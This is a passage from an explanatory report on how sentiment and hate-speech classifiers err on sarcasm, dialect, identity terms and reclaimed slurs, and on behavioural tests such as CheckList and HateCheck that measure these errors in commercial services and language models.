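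OpenAI has since released stronger models than o3 and GPT-4o, so these scores understate what current systems can do. The scores are also for detecting hate and abuse, and neither study tested whether a model that recognises Hausa insults might still misjudge a Hausa product review. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically. They want native or near-native speakers to check the results because the risk of false positives is high.

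## Sarcasm

Sarcastic writers mean something other than what they literally say. Someone who writes "Great, another three-hour delay" is complaining, although "great" is literally praise. A classifier can therefore misread sarcasm even when it's written in standard English.

### One complaint, three methods

If a word list gives "great" +3 and "delay" -1, the sarcastic post "Great, another delay" scores +2 and is classified as positive. Most readers can tell from "another" that the writer is fed up, but the list gives the word no value because it isn't an emotional word.

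A trained classifier can learn that "another" and "delay" together usually mean a complaint if its training data includes enough posts from stranded passengers. If it learned mainly from product reviews, where "great" is usually sincere, it may well label the delay post positive. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019), a study of customer service conversations, describes a complaint that three trained classifiers labelled positive because it contained the word "Awesome". The paper's own method did better by detecting that "not" applied to "able" elsewhere in the message, but this would not help with the delay post, which contains no "not".

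A large language model is trained on a great deal of writing about travel, so it will probably associate delays with annoyance and label the post negative. But that association could also cause an error, because a passenger stuck in traffic on the way to the airport might write the same words in relief.

A sentiment service that receives only the text of one post lacks the context needed to tell whether praise for a flight delay is sarcastic. The praise is probably sincere if the writer's previous post was "Still on the motorway, going to miss my flight". It is probably sarcastic if the flight had already been put back twice and the writer often opens complaints with "Great".

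Some sarcasm is undetectable without context. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) quotes a tweet that thanks a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The person who posted it explained that the writer had berated them in front of the audience.

### How much accuracy sarcasm costs

The clearest figures come from a research competition, *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2014), in which 44 teams labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organizers included some tweets that had carried the hashtag #sarcasm, without telling the teams. The winning system scored 71.0 out of 100 on ordinary tweets and 56.5 on the sarcastic ones. The runner-up's score dropped further, from 70.1 to 46.7. The highest score on the sarcastic tweets was 58.2.

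There were only 86 sarcastic tweets, and their labels are questionable. The people who labelled them did not see the hashtag and called 33 of them positive. Maynard and Greenwood (2014), in *Who cares about sarcastic tweets?*, labelled a different set of #sarcasm tweets with the hashtags visible, and judged only 6 of 68 opinions positive. Some of the 33 may therefore be complaints that the labellers took literally. A system that made the same mistake would have been marked correct, so the real loss of accuracy could be larger than the measured one.

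*Using Structured Representation and Data* cites an earlier study in which a sentiment system's failure to handle irony caused about 35% of its errors. The system was right about 89% of the time when it labelled a sentence negative, but only about 60% of the time when it labelled one positive. Sarcastic complaints would produce this pattern, because the system would label them positive.

Few studies have measured how well commercial classifiers handle sarcasm. The master's thesis *Evaluating the Performance of Cloud Based NLP APIs* (Nujat, 2025) tested services from Google Cloud, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft on a public collection of news headlines. All four were significantly less accurate on sarcastic headlines, often because they classified them by their openly positive or negative wording. The test differs from normal use, since satirical headlines are not much like customer complaints.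 Nujat also removed punctuation and very common words before sending the headlines, which may have deleted clues the services could have used.

Vendors mostly warn about sarcasm without publishing error rates, as Microsoft does for its sentiment service. Vonage, a communications company, compared four commercial services on its developer blog and found that all four scored "I am happy!" correctly, but cautioned that sarcasm makes accurate scoring harder. Customers cannot estimate from these warnings how many sarcastic complaints a service will classify as praise.

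### Why reversing the score is not enough

Detecting sarcasm separately and then reversing the sentiment score does not always give the right result. Maynard and Greenwood tried this with a word-list system that treated hashtags such as #sarcasm and #notreally as signals, and found tweets where it fails. In one, a person complained about waking up at 5:15 and added "#greatstart #sarcasm". Only "great start" is sarcastic, so reversing the score of the whole tweet would classify a sincere complaint as praise. The literal wording of another tweet, "It's not like I wanted to eat breakfast anyway", isn't positive, so there is no positive score to reverse.

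Maynard and Greenwood wrote rules to work out which part of a tweet the sarcasm applied to. Of the 44 opinions that their system detected in #sarcasm tweets, it labelled 12 (27%) correctly without the rules and 34 (77%) with them.

This large gain is close to a best case, because the system used the hashtag to identify the tweet as sarcastic. It is also less impressive than it looks, because 62 of the 68 opinions in the sample were negative. A system that labelled every opinion negative would have been right 91% of the time.

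Without a hashtag, the software has to rely on other signs. Maynard and Greenwood suggest checking for a strongly positive word used with something unpleasant, such as "brilliant" with "delay". That would flag the delay post as sarcastic, but it would also flag the sincere "Brilliant staff, they got us home despite the delay".

A sarcasm detector can add more errors than it removes if it flags sincere posts. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 posts as positive and 50 of them are sarcastic. A detector that catches 80% of the sarcasm and reverses those scores corrects 40 posts. If it also flags 10% of the 950 sincere posts, it wrongly reverses 95 scores, and total errors rise from 50 to 105. Maynard and Greenwood mention a French company, Spotter, whose reputation-analysis product was said to find sarcasm with 80% success. A customer would also need to know how often it flagged sincere posts.

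### Who decides what is sarcastic

Sarcasm detectors learn from labelled examples, and researchers have obtained the labels from hashtags, readers and the people who wrote the posts. These methods often give the same text different labels.

Researchers can most easily get labelled examples of sarcasm from tweets tagged #sarcasm, or Reddit comments that end in "/s", and they remove the tag before training. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) reports that they generally use tweets with tags such as #happy or #angry as sincere examples. A classifier trained on such data might partly learn to recognise openly emotional tweets instead of sarcasm. Tags are also unreliable. Someone may write "#sarcasm annoys me!" without being sarcastic, and Maynard and Greenwood found only two clear cases of verbal irony among 257 tweets tagged #irony.

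Readers often disagree with sarcasm hashtags. Oprea and Magdy examined 1,832 tweets from an older dataset, in which people had labeled the tweets without seeing the hashtags. These readers judged 58% of the tweets that had carried a sarcasm hashtag to be sincere. People may add the hashtag because the sarcasm would be hard to spot without it.

For their own dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to each send links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had posted. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and reworded it plainly. After quality checks, the dataset contained 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets, none with #sarcasm or the similar hashtags that earlier researchers had relied on.

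Oprea and Magdy then had three other people label some of the tweets and used the majority label. These readers missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that were meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic, 50 (45%) were sincere.

The right label for a sarcastic comment depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know what its customers think needs a label that reflects what the writer meant. For a toxicity score, how readers take the comment matters, even if they misunderstand the joke.

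### Testing against the author's meaning

Oprea and Magdy found that sarcasm detectors that did well on older datasets did badly on iSarcasm. The best model's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.874 on a dataset labelled by hashtag but only 0.364 on iSarcasm, where human readers scored 0.616.

The model's main error was flagging sincere tweets as sarcastic. It found 79% of the sarcastic tweets, more than the readers did, but only 24% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. About one tweet in six was sarcastic, so the model must have flagged more than half of the sincere tweets. The readers flagged 13% of the sincere tweets.

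*SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) was a competition to detect sarcasm in English and Arabic texts labelled by the people who wrote them. The test set for each language had 200 sarcastic and 1,200 non-sarcastic texts.

| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Best F-score for detecting sarcasm | 0.605 | 0.563 |
| Organizers' baseline, a standard language model with extra training | 0.348 | 0.480 |
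| Best accuracy at picking the sarcastic text from a pair | 87% | 93% |

In the English contest, 15 of the 43 teams scored below 0.25, which is what a program that flagged every text as sarcastic would have scored. The winning team combined three models and added training data from other sarcasm datasets.

The last row shows how much easier it is to identify sarcasm when a plain version is available for comparison. Each pair contained a sarcastic text and its author's sincere rewording, so the software only had to pick which of the two was sarcastic. Software that monitors real posts doesn't have a sincere rewording to compare with each post.

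The competition may also have been easier than detecting sarcasm in ordinary posts. The organizers asked people to write sarcastic texts on the spot for the tests, and they suspect that these texts contain clearer signs of sarcasm.

### Australian, Indian and British English

Readers from different countries also disagree about sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. The Indians disagreed with the Americans more than the Americans disagreed with one another.

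*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for testing how well models classify sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English. It contains Google reviews of places in each country and comments from Reddit forums about each country. A native speaker of each variety labelled its texts for both sentiment and sarcasm. The dataset includes only reviews with two or four stars, because one-star and five-star reviews were too easy to classify.

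They then trained nine language models on each variety. The table gives the average results. These F-scores are the mean of the scores for sarcastic and sincere texts (or for positive and negative ones), so they are not comparable with those from iSarcasm or SemEval-2022.

| | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
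| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Share of Reddit comments that are sarcastic | 42% | 13% | 22% |
| Sarcasm score of a model that never predicts sarcasm | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The last row is the score of a model that never predicts sarcasm, calculated from the share of sarcastic comments. The tested models beat it by 0.25 in Australian English but by only 0.09 in Indian English, so they learned even less about Indian sarcasm than their scores suggest. The best models, Mistral and the older multilingual model mBERT, both averaged 0.68 across the three varieties.

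When Srirag and colleagues trained Mistral on sarcasm from one country, its scores on sarcasm from the other two countries fell. Its sentiment scores changed much less.

In a sample of 90 Indian texts that Mistral misclassified, the researchers counted 97 features of Indian dialect. They found 9 such features in 70 misclassified Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. Dialect may have caused some of the Indian errors, but the researchers did not count these features in correctly classified texts, where Indian English probably also has more of them.

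The sarcasm labels are uncertain because one person per country assigned them. When a second native speaker relabelled 50 texts from each variety, the two annotators agreed less about sarcasm than about sentiment in all three varieties. The forums also covered different subjects, including Australian politics, Bollywood gossip and British memes, so the shares of sarcastic comments do not show that Australians are more sarcastic.

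How much sarcasm matters to a company depends on where its text comes from. Among the Google reviews, 7% were sarcastic in Australia, 1% in India and close to zero in Britain. Sarcasm is a much smaller problem for a hotel chain that analyses only its reviews than for one that also follows Reddit.

### Current language models

The best recent results for detecting sarcasm in written English are close to perfect. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) ranks dozens of models on a benchmark that includes posts whose sarcasm is hard to detect.

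| Model | Hard sarcasm identified | Cost per 50,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | $5.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 100% | $1.18 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | $5.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5% | $0.98 |

Price was a poor predictor of how well a model detected sarcasm. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all the sarcasm at about half the cost of GPT-4o-mini, which missed most of it. Product family was also a poor predictor, since GPT-5 Nano did far worse than GPT-5 Mini. A company that switches to a smaller model to save money could start counting sarcastic complaints as praise without noticing.

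These percentages count only missed sarcasm. They measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, not whether a model recovers what the author of a real post meant. Several models reached 100%, so the benchmark is too easy to distinguish between the best ones.

### Sincere posts read as sarcasm

A model can detect nearly all sarcasm if it flags too many posts as sarcastic. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports that GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, identified 97% of the sarcastic posts in a test on posts that combine text and images, but only 59% of the posts it flagged were sarcastic. Given its overall accuracy of 71%, it must have flagged nearly half of the sincere posts. A sentiment tool that used such a model to reverse scores would misclassify much sincere praise as complaints.

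The opening words of a post may trigger some of these errors. *SarcasmBench* (2024) gives the example "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend", which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all called sarcastic. The dataset labels the sentence sincere, and the paper suggests that the models had learned to associate "I just love" with sarcasm. But many readers would also call the sentence sarcastic, and the label may be wrong. Claude 3 took "i love doing laundry" literally, although the dataset labels it sarcastic. Neither sentence contains enough information to tell whether the writer was being sarcastic.

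*When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested two models on English and Mandarin speech and found that adding expressive audio made them label more sincere remarks as sarcastic without helping them detect more real sarcasm. The models reacted to high pitch and irregular pauses, which did not match how the sarcastic speakers sounded in either language. Altering only the pitch and pauses of recordings raised the false positive rate to as much as 60%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview showed the same pattern. A call centre using such a model might record an excited, grateful customer as sarcastic.

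### What context adds

Extra information therefore helps only if the model uses it correctly. For written posts, researchers have mainly tried adding the author's history. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), an earlier paper by Oprea and Magdy, built a profile of each author from their previous tweets and gave it to a classifier along with the tweet to be classified. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy call the results of such models encouraging, but point out that researchers trained and tested them on labels from hashtags or readers. Because of this, the results do not show how much an author's history helps a model identify what the author meant.

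Missing context may also explain fewer errors than the delay example suggests. Srirag and colleagues judged that 14 of the 213 misclassified texts they examined needed more context, while 76 contained local colloquial expressions. That sample includes sentiment errors as well as sarcasm errors. The count of 14 may also be too low, because a reader who misses a reference may not realise that context is missing.

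Software could flag texts that need more context instead of labeling them anyway. *Nek Minit* (2025) adds written explanations to 150 sarcastic texts from each of BESSTIE's Australian and Indian collections, and it lets a model answer that it needs more context. A sentiment tool with that option could send "Great, another three-hour delay" to a person who can look up the flight and read the customer's earlier messages.

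## How behavioural tests work and what they have found

A behavioural test is a set of short inputs with known correct outputs, written to check one ability of a model. Testers use it to look for faults that affect only one kind of text, which overall accuracy can hide. They need only the model's outputs, so they can test a commercial API in the same way as a downloaded model.

### The CheckList method

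Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from the way engineers test ordinary software. The tester fills in a grid. Each row is an ability that the model needs, such as handling negation, typos, people's names, changes of opinion or mentions of social groups. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer. A sentiment model should label "I didn't love the food" negative.
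- An invariance test changes a detail that should make no difference. If a tweet asks an airline to start flying to Cuba, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" should not affect its sentiment.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the score more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the text, so nobody has to label the original. A company can run them on its own customers' posts. Hartmann and colleagues ran an invariance test when they swapped "Muslim" and "Christian" in their audit of moderation services.

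For minimum functionality tests, testers usually start from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Three negations, four verbs and five things make 60 sentences. CheckList's software also uses a language model to suggest words to fill a blank. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them into positive and negative lists.

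Each test produces a failure rate, the share of cases in which the model breaks the rule. If the model labels 12 of the 60 negative sentences positive or neutral, the failure rate is 20%. In invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1. Without that margin, a post on the border between two labels could fail because of a trivial change in probability.

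### Tests for dialect, identity terms and sarcasm

A tester could check a sentiment service for errors on AAE, identity terms and sarcasm with three small tests like these:

| Subject | Test sentences | Expected output | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | "The staff at that {place} be helping me every time" and "The staff at that {place} help me every time" | Positive for both | The labels match and the scores differ by no more than 0.1 |
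| Identity terms | "My {group} neighbour takes the bus to work", with "gay", "straight", "Muslim", "Christian", "deaf" and "tall" | Neutral for all six | Every label is neutral, and the highest and lowest scores differ by no more than 0.1 |
| Sarcasm | "Great, another {problem}. Just what I needed before {event}" and "Great, no {problem}. Just what I needed before {event}" | Negative for the first, positive for the second | Both labels are correct |

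The AAE test is an invariance test. It contains no swearing or slang, so the grammar would be the likely cause of a failure. A service that labels both versions neutral passes because the dialect made no difference. It would still fail a minimum functionality test on the same sentences. AAE speakers should check that the first sentence sounds natural and means the same as the second.

The identity test checks scores as well as labels because two sentences can both be labelled neutral and still score differently. Google's 2017 scores for "I'm straight" and "I'm gay", for example, were both close enough to zero to count as neutral, but they were 0.2 apart and would fail.

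In the sarcasm test, "Just what I needed" makes the sarcasm clear without adding an openly negative word. A model that always counts "great" as positive will label both sentences positive, and one that counts every mention of a delay as a complaint will label both negative. Either model labels half the sentences correctly but fails every pair.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon in 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and again in April 2020, with similar results. They ran the invariance and directional tests on tweets about airlines. For comparison, they also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two open language models, after training them to classify film reviews. The table shows some of the failure rates.

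| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion ("That cabin crew is extraordinary") | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Place name swapped | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Person's name swapped | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Random link or username added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Insult added ("You are lame") | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
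| Changed opinion ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Negated complaint ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

The services did worst when the negation came at the end of the sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted either "positive" or "neutral" as correct, so a service failed only when it labelled a pleasantly surprised passenger's comment as negative. The task was possible with the technology of the time, since RoBERTa failed on only 7.2% of these sentences.

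Google's service changed its prediction for about one tweet in five when only the place name changed. If an airline had used the service to compare its airports, some of the apparent difference between two cities could have come from their names.

All three services passed the identity test, labelling every sentence of the form "I am a {group} {noun}" neutral, including "I am a black woman". BERT always labelled these sentences negative when the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive for groups such as Asian and straight. It was trained on reviews labelled only positive or negative, which explains why it seldom predicted "neutral" and failed 94.6% of a separate set of neutral sentences. This doesn't explain why its labels differed between groups.

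Google's pass suggests that its service has improved since 2017, when it scored "I'm homosexual" as negative. But Ribeiro and colleagues report only the labels, so the scores may still have varied by group. They also point out that passing such a simple check does not make a model fair.

The failure rates do not show how often the services misread ordinary posts, because Ribeiro and colleagues wrote many tests and published a selection with high failure rates. Accuracy on ordinary text can be just as misleading. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed most of the tests with a negation at the end.

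The results are now too old to help customers choose between services. But Ribeiro and colleagues published their tests, so customers can rerun them on the current versions.

### Does CheckList help people find faults?

Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its model on public datasets and on its own collections of difficult text, including examples of negation and emojis. When customers reported errors, the team added examples to those collections.

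Using CheckList, the team thought of about 30 tests and had time to build about 20. Some covered problems that Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and complaints that depend on what a customer expects ("There was no AC"). The team found many faults it had not known about, even in how its model handled negation, and said it would adopt the method. The paper does not report how many faults the team found or later fixed. Ribeiro himself worked for Microsoft's research division.

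The researchers also ran a controlled study with 18 people experienced with language software. Each participant had two hours to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six received no guidance, six received CheckList's list of abilities, and six received both the list and the template software. Participants rated each fault from 1 to 5, and the last row counts the faults rated 3 ("worth investigating and fixing") or higher.

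| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the list. People who also had templates produced about 40 times as many examples per test but found only slightly more faults. With six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. A company with little time would probably gain more from listing the kinds of text its customers write than from generating thousands of sentences.

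### Newer tests of sentiment

Software engineers call invariance and directional tests "metamorphic" tests. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 of them from 44 papers. One, for example, changes a full stop to an exclamation mark, which should strengthen the sentiment. They built software to run 36 of the 191 and used it to test the large language models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 runs.

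The models failed an average of 18% of the tests across several language tasks. But when the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. An automatic edit can change what a sentence means, in which case the model is right to change its answer. If 60% of all the failures were real, the true failure rate would be about 11%. Testers who generate examples automatically therefore need to read a sample of the failures before reporting a rate.

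At least one small sentiment model still handles negation poorly. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested a version of DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on about 200 short reviews. The label stayed the same after every synonym swap, 98.5% of typos and 96.5% of changes in word order. Adding a negation should have reversed the label but did so only 28.5% of the time. Some of these failures were probably correct answers, because simple rules inserted the negations and one "not" doesn't always reverse a whole review.

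Current large language models do much better on a harder kind of edit. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese companies in September 2026 on 2,438 pairs of film reviews. In each pair, a person had edited the original as little as possible to reverse its sentiment. The models labelled 92% to 95% of the texts correctly.

The four models did worst on negative reviews that people had edited to be positive, getting 78% to 90% of them right, compared with 94% to 98% of the other reviews. When all four made the same mistake on one of these reviews, their explanations usually mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm. Some edits may have left real complaints in the text, so the models may not always have been wrong. But a model that mistakes sincere praise for sarcasm would also label these reviews negative.

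None of these newer studies tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to hate speech in English. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American organizations, most of which monitor online hate. One interviewee said that moderation systems catch people who quote abuse to criticize it, and HateCheck has two tests for such counter-speech.

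HateCheck tests 29 abilities, chosen from an initial list of 59. The researchers dropped those that required context beyond a single post and those for which people disagreed about the right answer. They left out humour, for example, because whether a joke is hateful is often a value judgement.

Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones. The researchers wrote each harmless sentence by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". A model that relies only on the word "immigrants" will label both sentences the same way and get one of them wrong.

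Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 sentences, most of them by filling 460 templates with names of seven groups or with slurs. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence without further context. For 99.4% of the sentences, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed the other 22 and every sentence made from the same templates, to keep coverage similar across groups. That left 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless sentences.

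#### Results for Perspective and SiftNinja

The researchers tested two commercial services: Perspective, whose "identity attack" score they used with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a moderation service from Two Hat. They also trained two BERT models on the Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues had examined for bias against AAE. The table shows the share of sentences that each system classified correctly in late 2020 and early 2021.

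| | Perspective | SiftNinja | BERT, "offensive" dataset | BERT, "abusive" dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 89.5% | 9.0% | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| All harmless sentences | 48.2% | 86.6% | 36.0% | 48.5% |
| Harmless swearing | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 84.1% | 100.0% | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% | 18.5% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
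| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 15.6% | 79.8% | 26.6% | 32.9% |

SiftNinja classified most harmless sentences correctly only because it flagged so few sentences overall. It missed 91% of the hateful sentences and 92% of those that openly express hatred, such as "I hate [group]". It flagged sentences with slurs more often, including half of the hateful ones and more than 80% of the harmless sentences with a reclaimed slur.

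Perspective caught most of the hate speech but also flagged nearly all the sentences that negated or criticized hate speech. A site that removed everything Perspective flagged would have deleted many replies defending the targets of abuse.

All four models did badly on reclaimed slurs, and the two commercial services did worst. Perspective classified 23 of the 81 sentences correctly, and all 23 contained either "queer" or "bitch". It flagged every reclaimed use of the n-word and of two anti-gay slurs. The test covers only five words, so a model's score depends heavily on which words the researchers chose. When Röttger and colleagues later adapted HateCheck to ten other languages, they left this test out because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of reclaimed slurs.

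Perspective's near-perfect result on harmless swearing shows that it could distinguish different uses of some words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* suggests that this is because training data contains many harmless examples of swearing for emphasis but few of slurs used in solidarity.

HateCheck fills the same templates with the names of seven groups, so it also measures whether a classifier is less accurate for some groups than for others. Perspective was about 80% accurate for each group. The BERT model trained on the "offensive" dataset was 35% accurate on sentences about women and 69% to 74% accurate on the same sentences about the other six.

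### HateCheck on newer systems

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran HateCheck on three moderation systems in April and May 2025. In the table, a text counts as flagged based only on its hate score, again with a threshold of 0.5.

| System | Hateful sentences caught | Harmless sentences left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 2020 | 89.5% | 48.2% |
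| Perspective, 2025 | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service, 2025 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta), 2025 | 80.7% | 97.3% |

Perspective had become much less likely to flag harmless sentences, but it also missed more hate. Its scores may have fallen for all sentences, or it may have become better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. The overall totals are consistent with both explanations, and Willats and colleagues did not publish results for each test.

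OpenAI's service flagged only 23 of HateCheck's harmless sentences. Even if all 23 contained reclaimed slurs, it would have classified 58 of the 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs correctly, or 72%, far more than any model tested in 2020 and 2021. But HateCheck has been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences.

The result also depends on which scores a customer uses. When a high score in any of OpenAI's categories counted as a flag, the service flagged 413 harmless sentences instead of 23. Some of these flags were reasonable. HateCheck counts "I will hurt you" as harmless, for example, because it does not attack a social group. But only 127 of the harmless sentences abuse individuals or unprotected groups such as capitalists, so at least 286 of the flags were for other sentences.

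Willats and colleagues work for Contextual AI, which was promoting its own moderation system, and one of them helped create HateCheck. The paper also reports a high score for the company's system, but the published counts add up to more hateful sentences than the test contains.

They also filled HateCheck's templates with three new groups: Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people. OpenAI's accuracy fell to 89% and Perspective's to 29%. Many definitions of hate speech do not cover these groups, so a low score may reflect a difference in policy. A site that wants to protect them would still need to know that a low-scoring tool often fails to do so.

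#### Old faults in open systems

Open systems still flag many harmless sentences. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested the word list, toxicity classifier and chatbot guard models on HateCheck's English sentences as well as in other languages. It left out sentences abusing people or things outside the protected groups, which a site might reasonably want to flag.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implied hate missed |
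|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the counter-speech. PolyGuard caught almost all the implied hate but flagged more harmless sentences than the word list.

Large language models given a simple instruction did better. Wang and Song ran HateCheck on the four models they had tested on film reviews, and all four scored above 95% when accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences counted equally. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the most trouble with counter-speech that quotes hate, but it still classified 146 of the 173 sentences correctly, compared with 27 for Perspective in 2020.

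Reclaimed slurs remained a problem. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, and 8 of them contained a reclaimed slur.

Some models also still missed hateful sentences about women more often than otherwise identical sentences about the other six groups. The difference was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech, but described the same sentence about women as "strong personal dislike".

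Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet the gaps for women shrank only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, changes that could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points as it missed more hate against them. A site that writes its policy into a prompt should therefore retest each group after every change.

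All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences. In 24 of these, they flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. Many sites would want to catch such a post, so these errors mostly come from a difference in definitions.

#### Reclaimed slurs in posts

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on reclaimed slurs outside HateCheck's templates. The nine were Perspective, four general language models and four moderation systems, including OpenAI's current service and Llama Guard 3. The test used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the targeted community. About half the posts came from Twitter, and most of the rest came from DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to trick hate-speech classifiers.

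No system reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general models. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the software. The annotators judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually cannot determine. Some systems report only whether a post is safe. The researchers counted every "unsafe" verdict from these systems as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, even though a system could have flagged the post for another reason, such as sexual content.

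## What behavioural tests miss

### What a pass means

A failure on a behavioural test is easier to interpret than a pass. A sentiment service that labels "The food is not poor" negative has a fault, however well it does elsewhere. A pass shows only that the service can handle the sentences tested. When Microsoft, Google and Amazon all passed the identity test, Ribeiro and colleagues took this to mean only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

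A perfect score puts a likely upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a service labels 300 test sentences correctly. If it failed on 1% of such sentences, its chance of labelling all 300 correctly would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so a customer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

This calculation treats the 300 sentences as independent tests, but sentences made from a template often test the same thing. The template "I am a {group} {noun}" produces 300 sentences from 20 groups and 15 nouns. If the service reacts only to the group's name, the 15 sentences about each group amount to one test, and the customer has 20 results instead of 300.

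| What the service reacts to | Separate results | Highest likely failure rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence as a whole | 300 | 1% |
| Only the group's name | 20 | 14% |
| Only the template | 1 | 95% |

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* allows for this by resampling whole templates instead of single sentences when it calculates margins of error. It also estimates how many sentences testers need to compare languages or dialects. If a system's error rate is 10% in most languages or dialects, testers need about 200 sentences in each to have an 80% chance of detecting one with a 20% error rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% error rate. HateCheck has only 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs.

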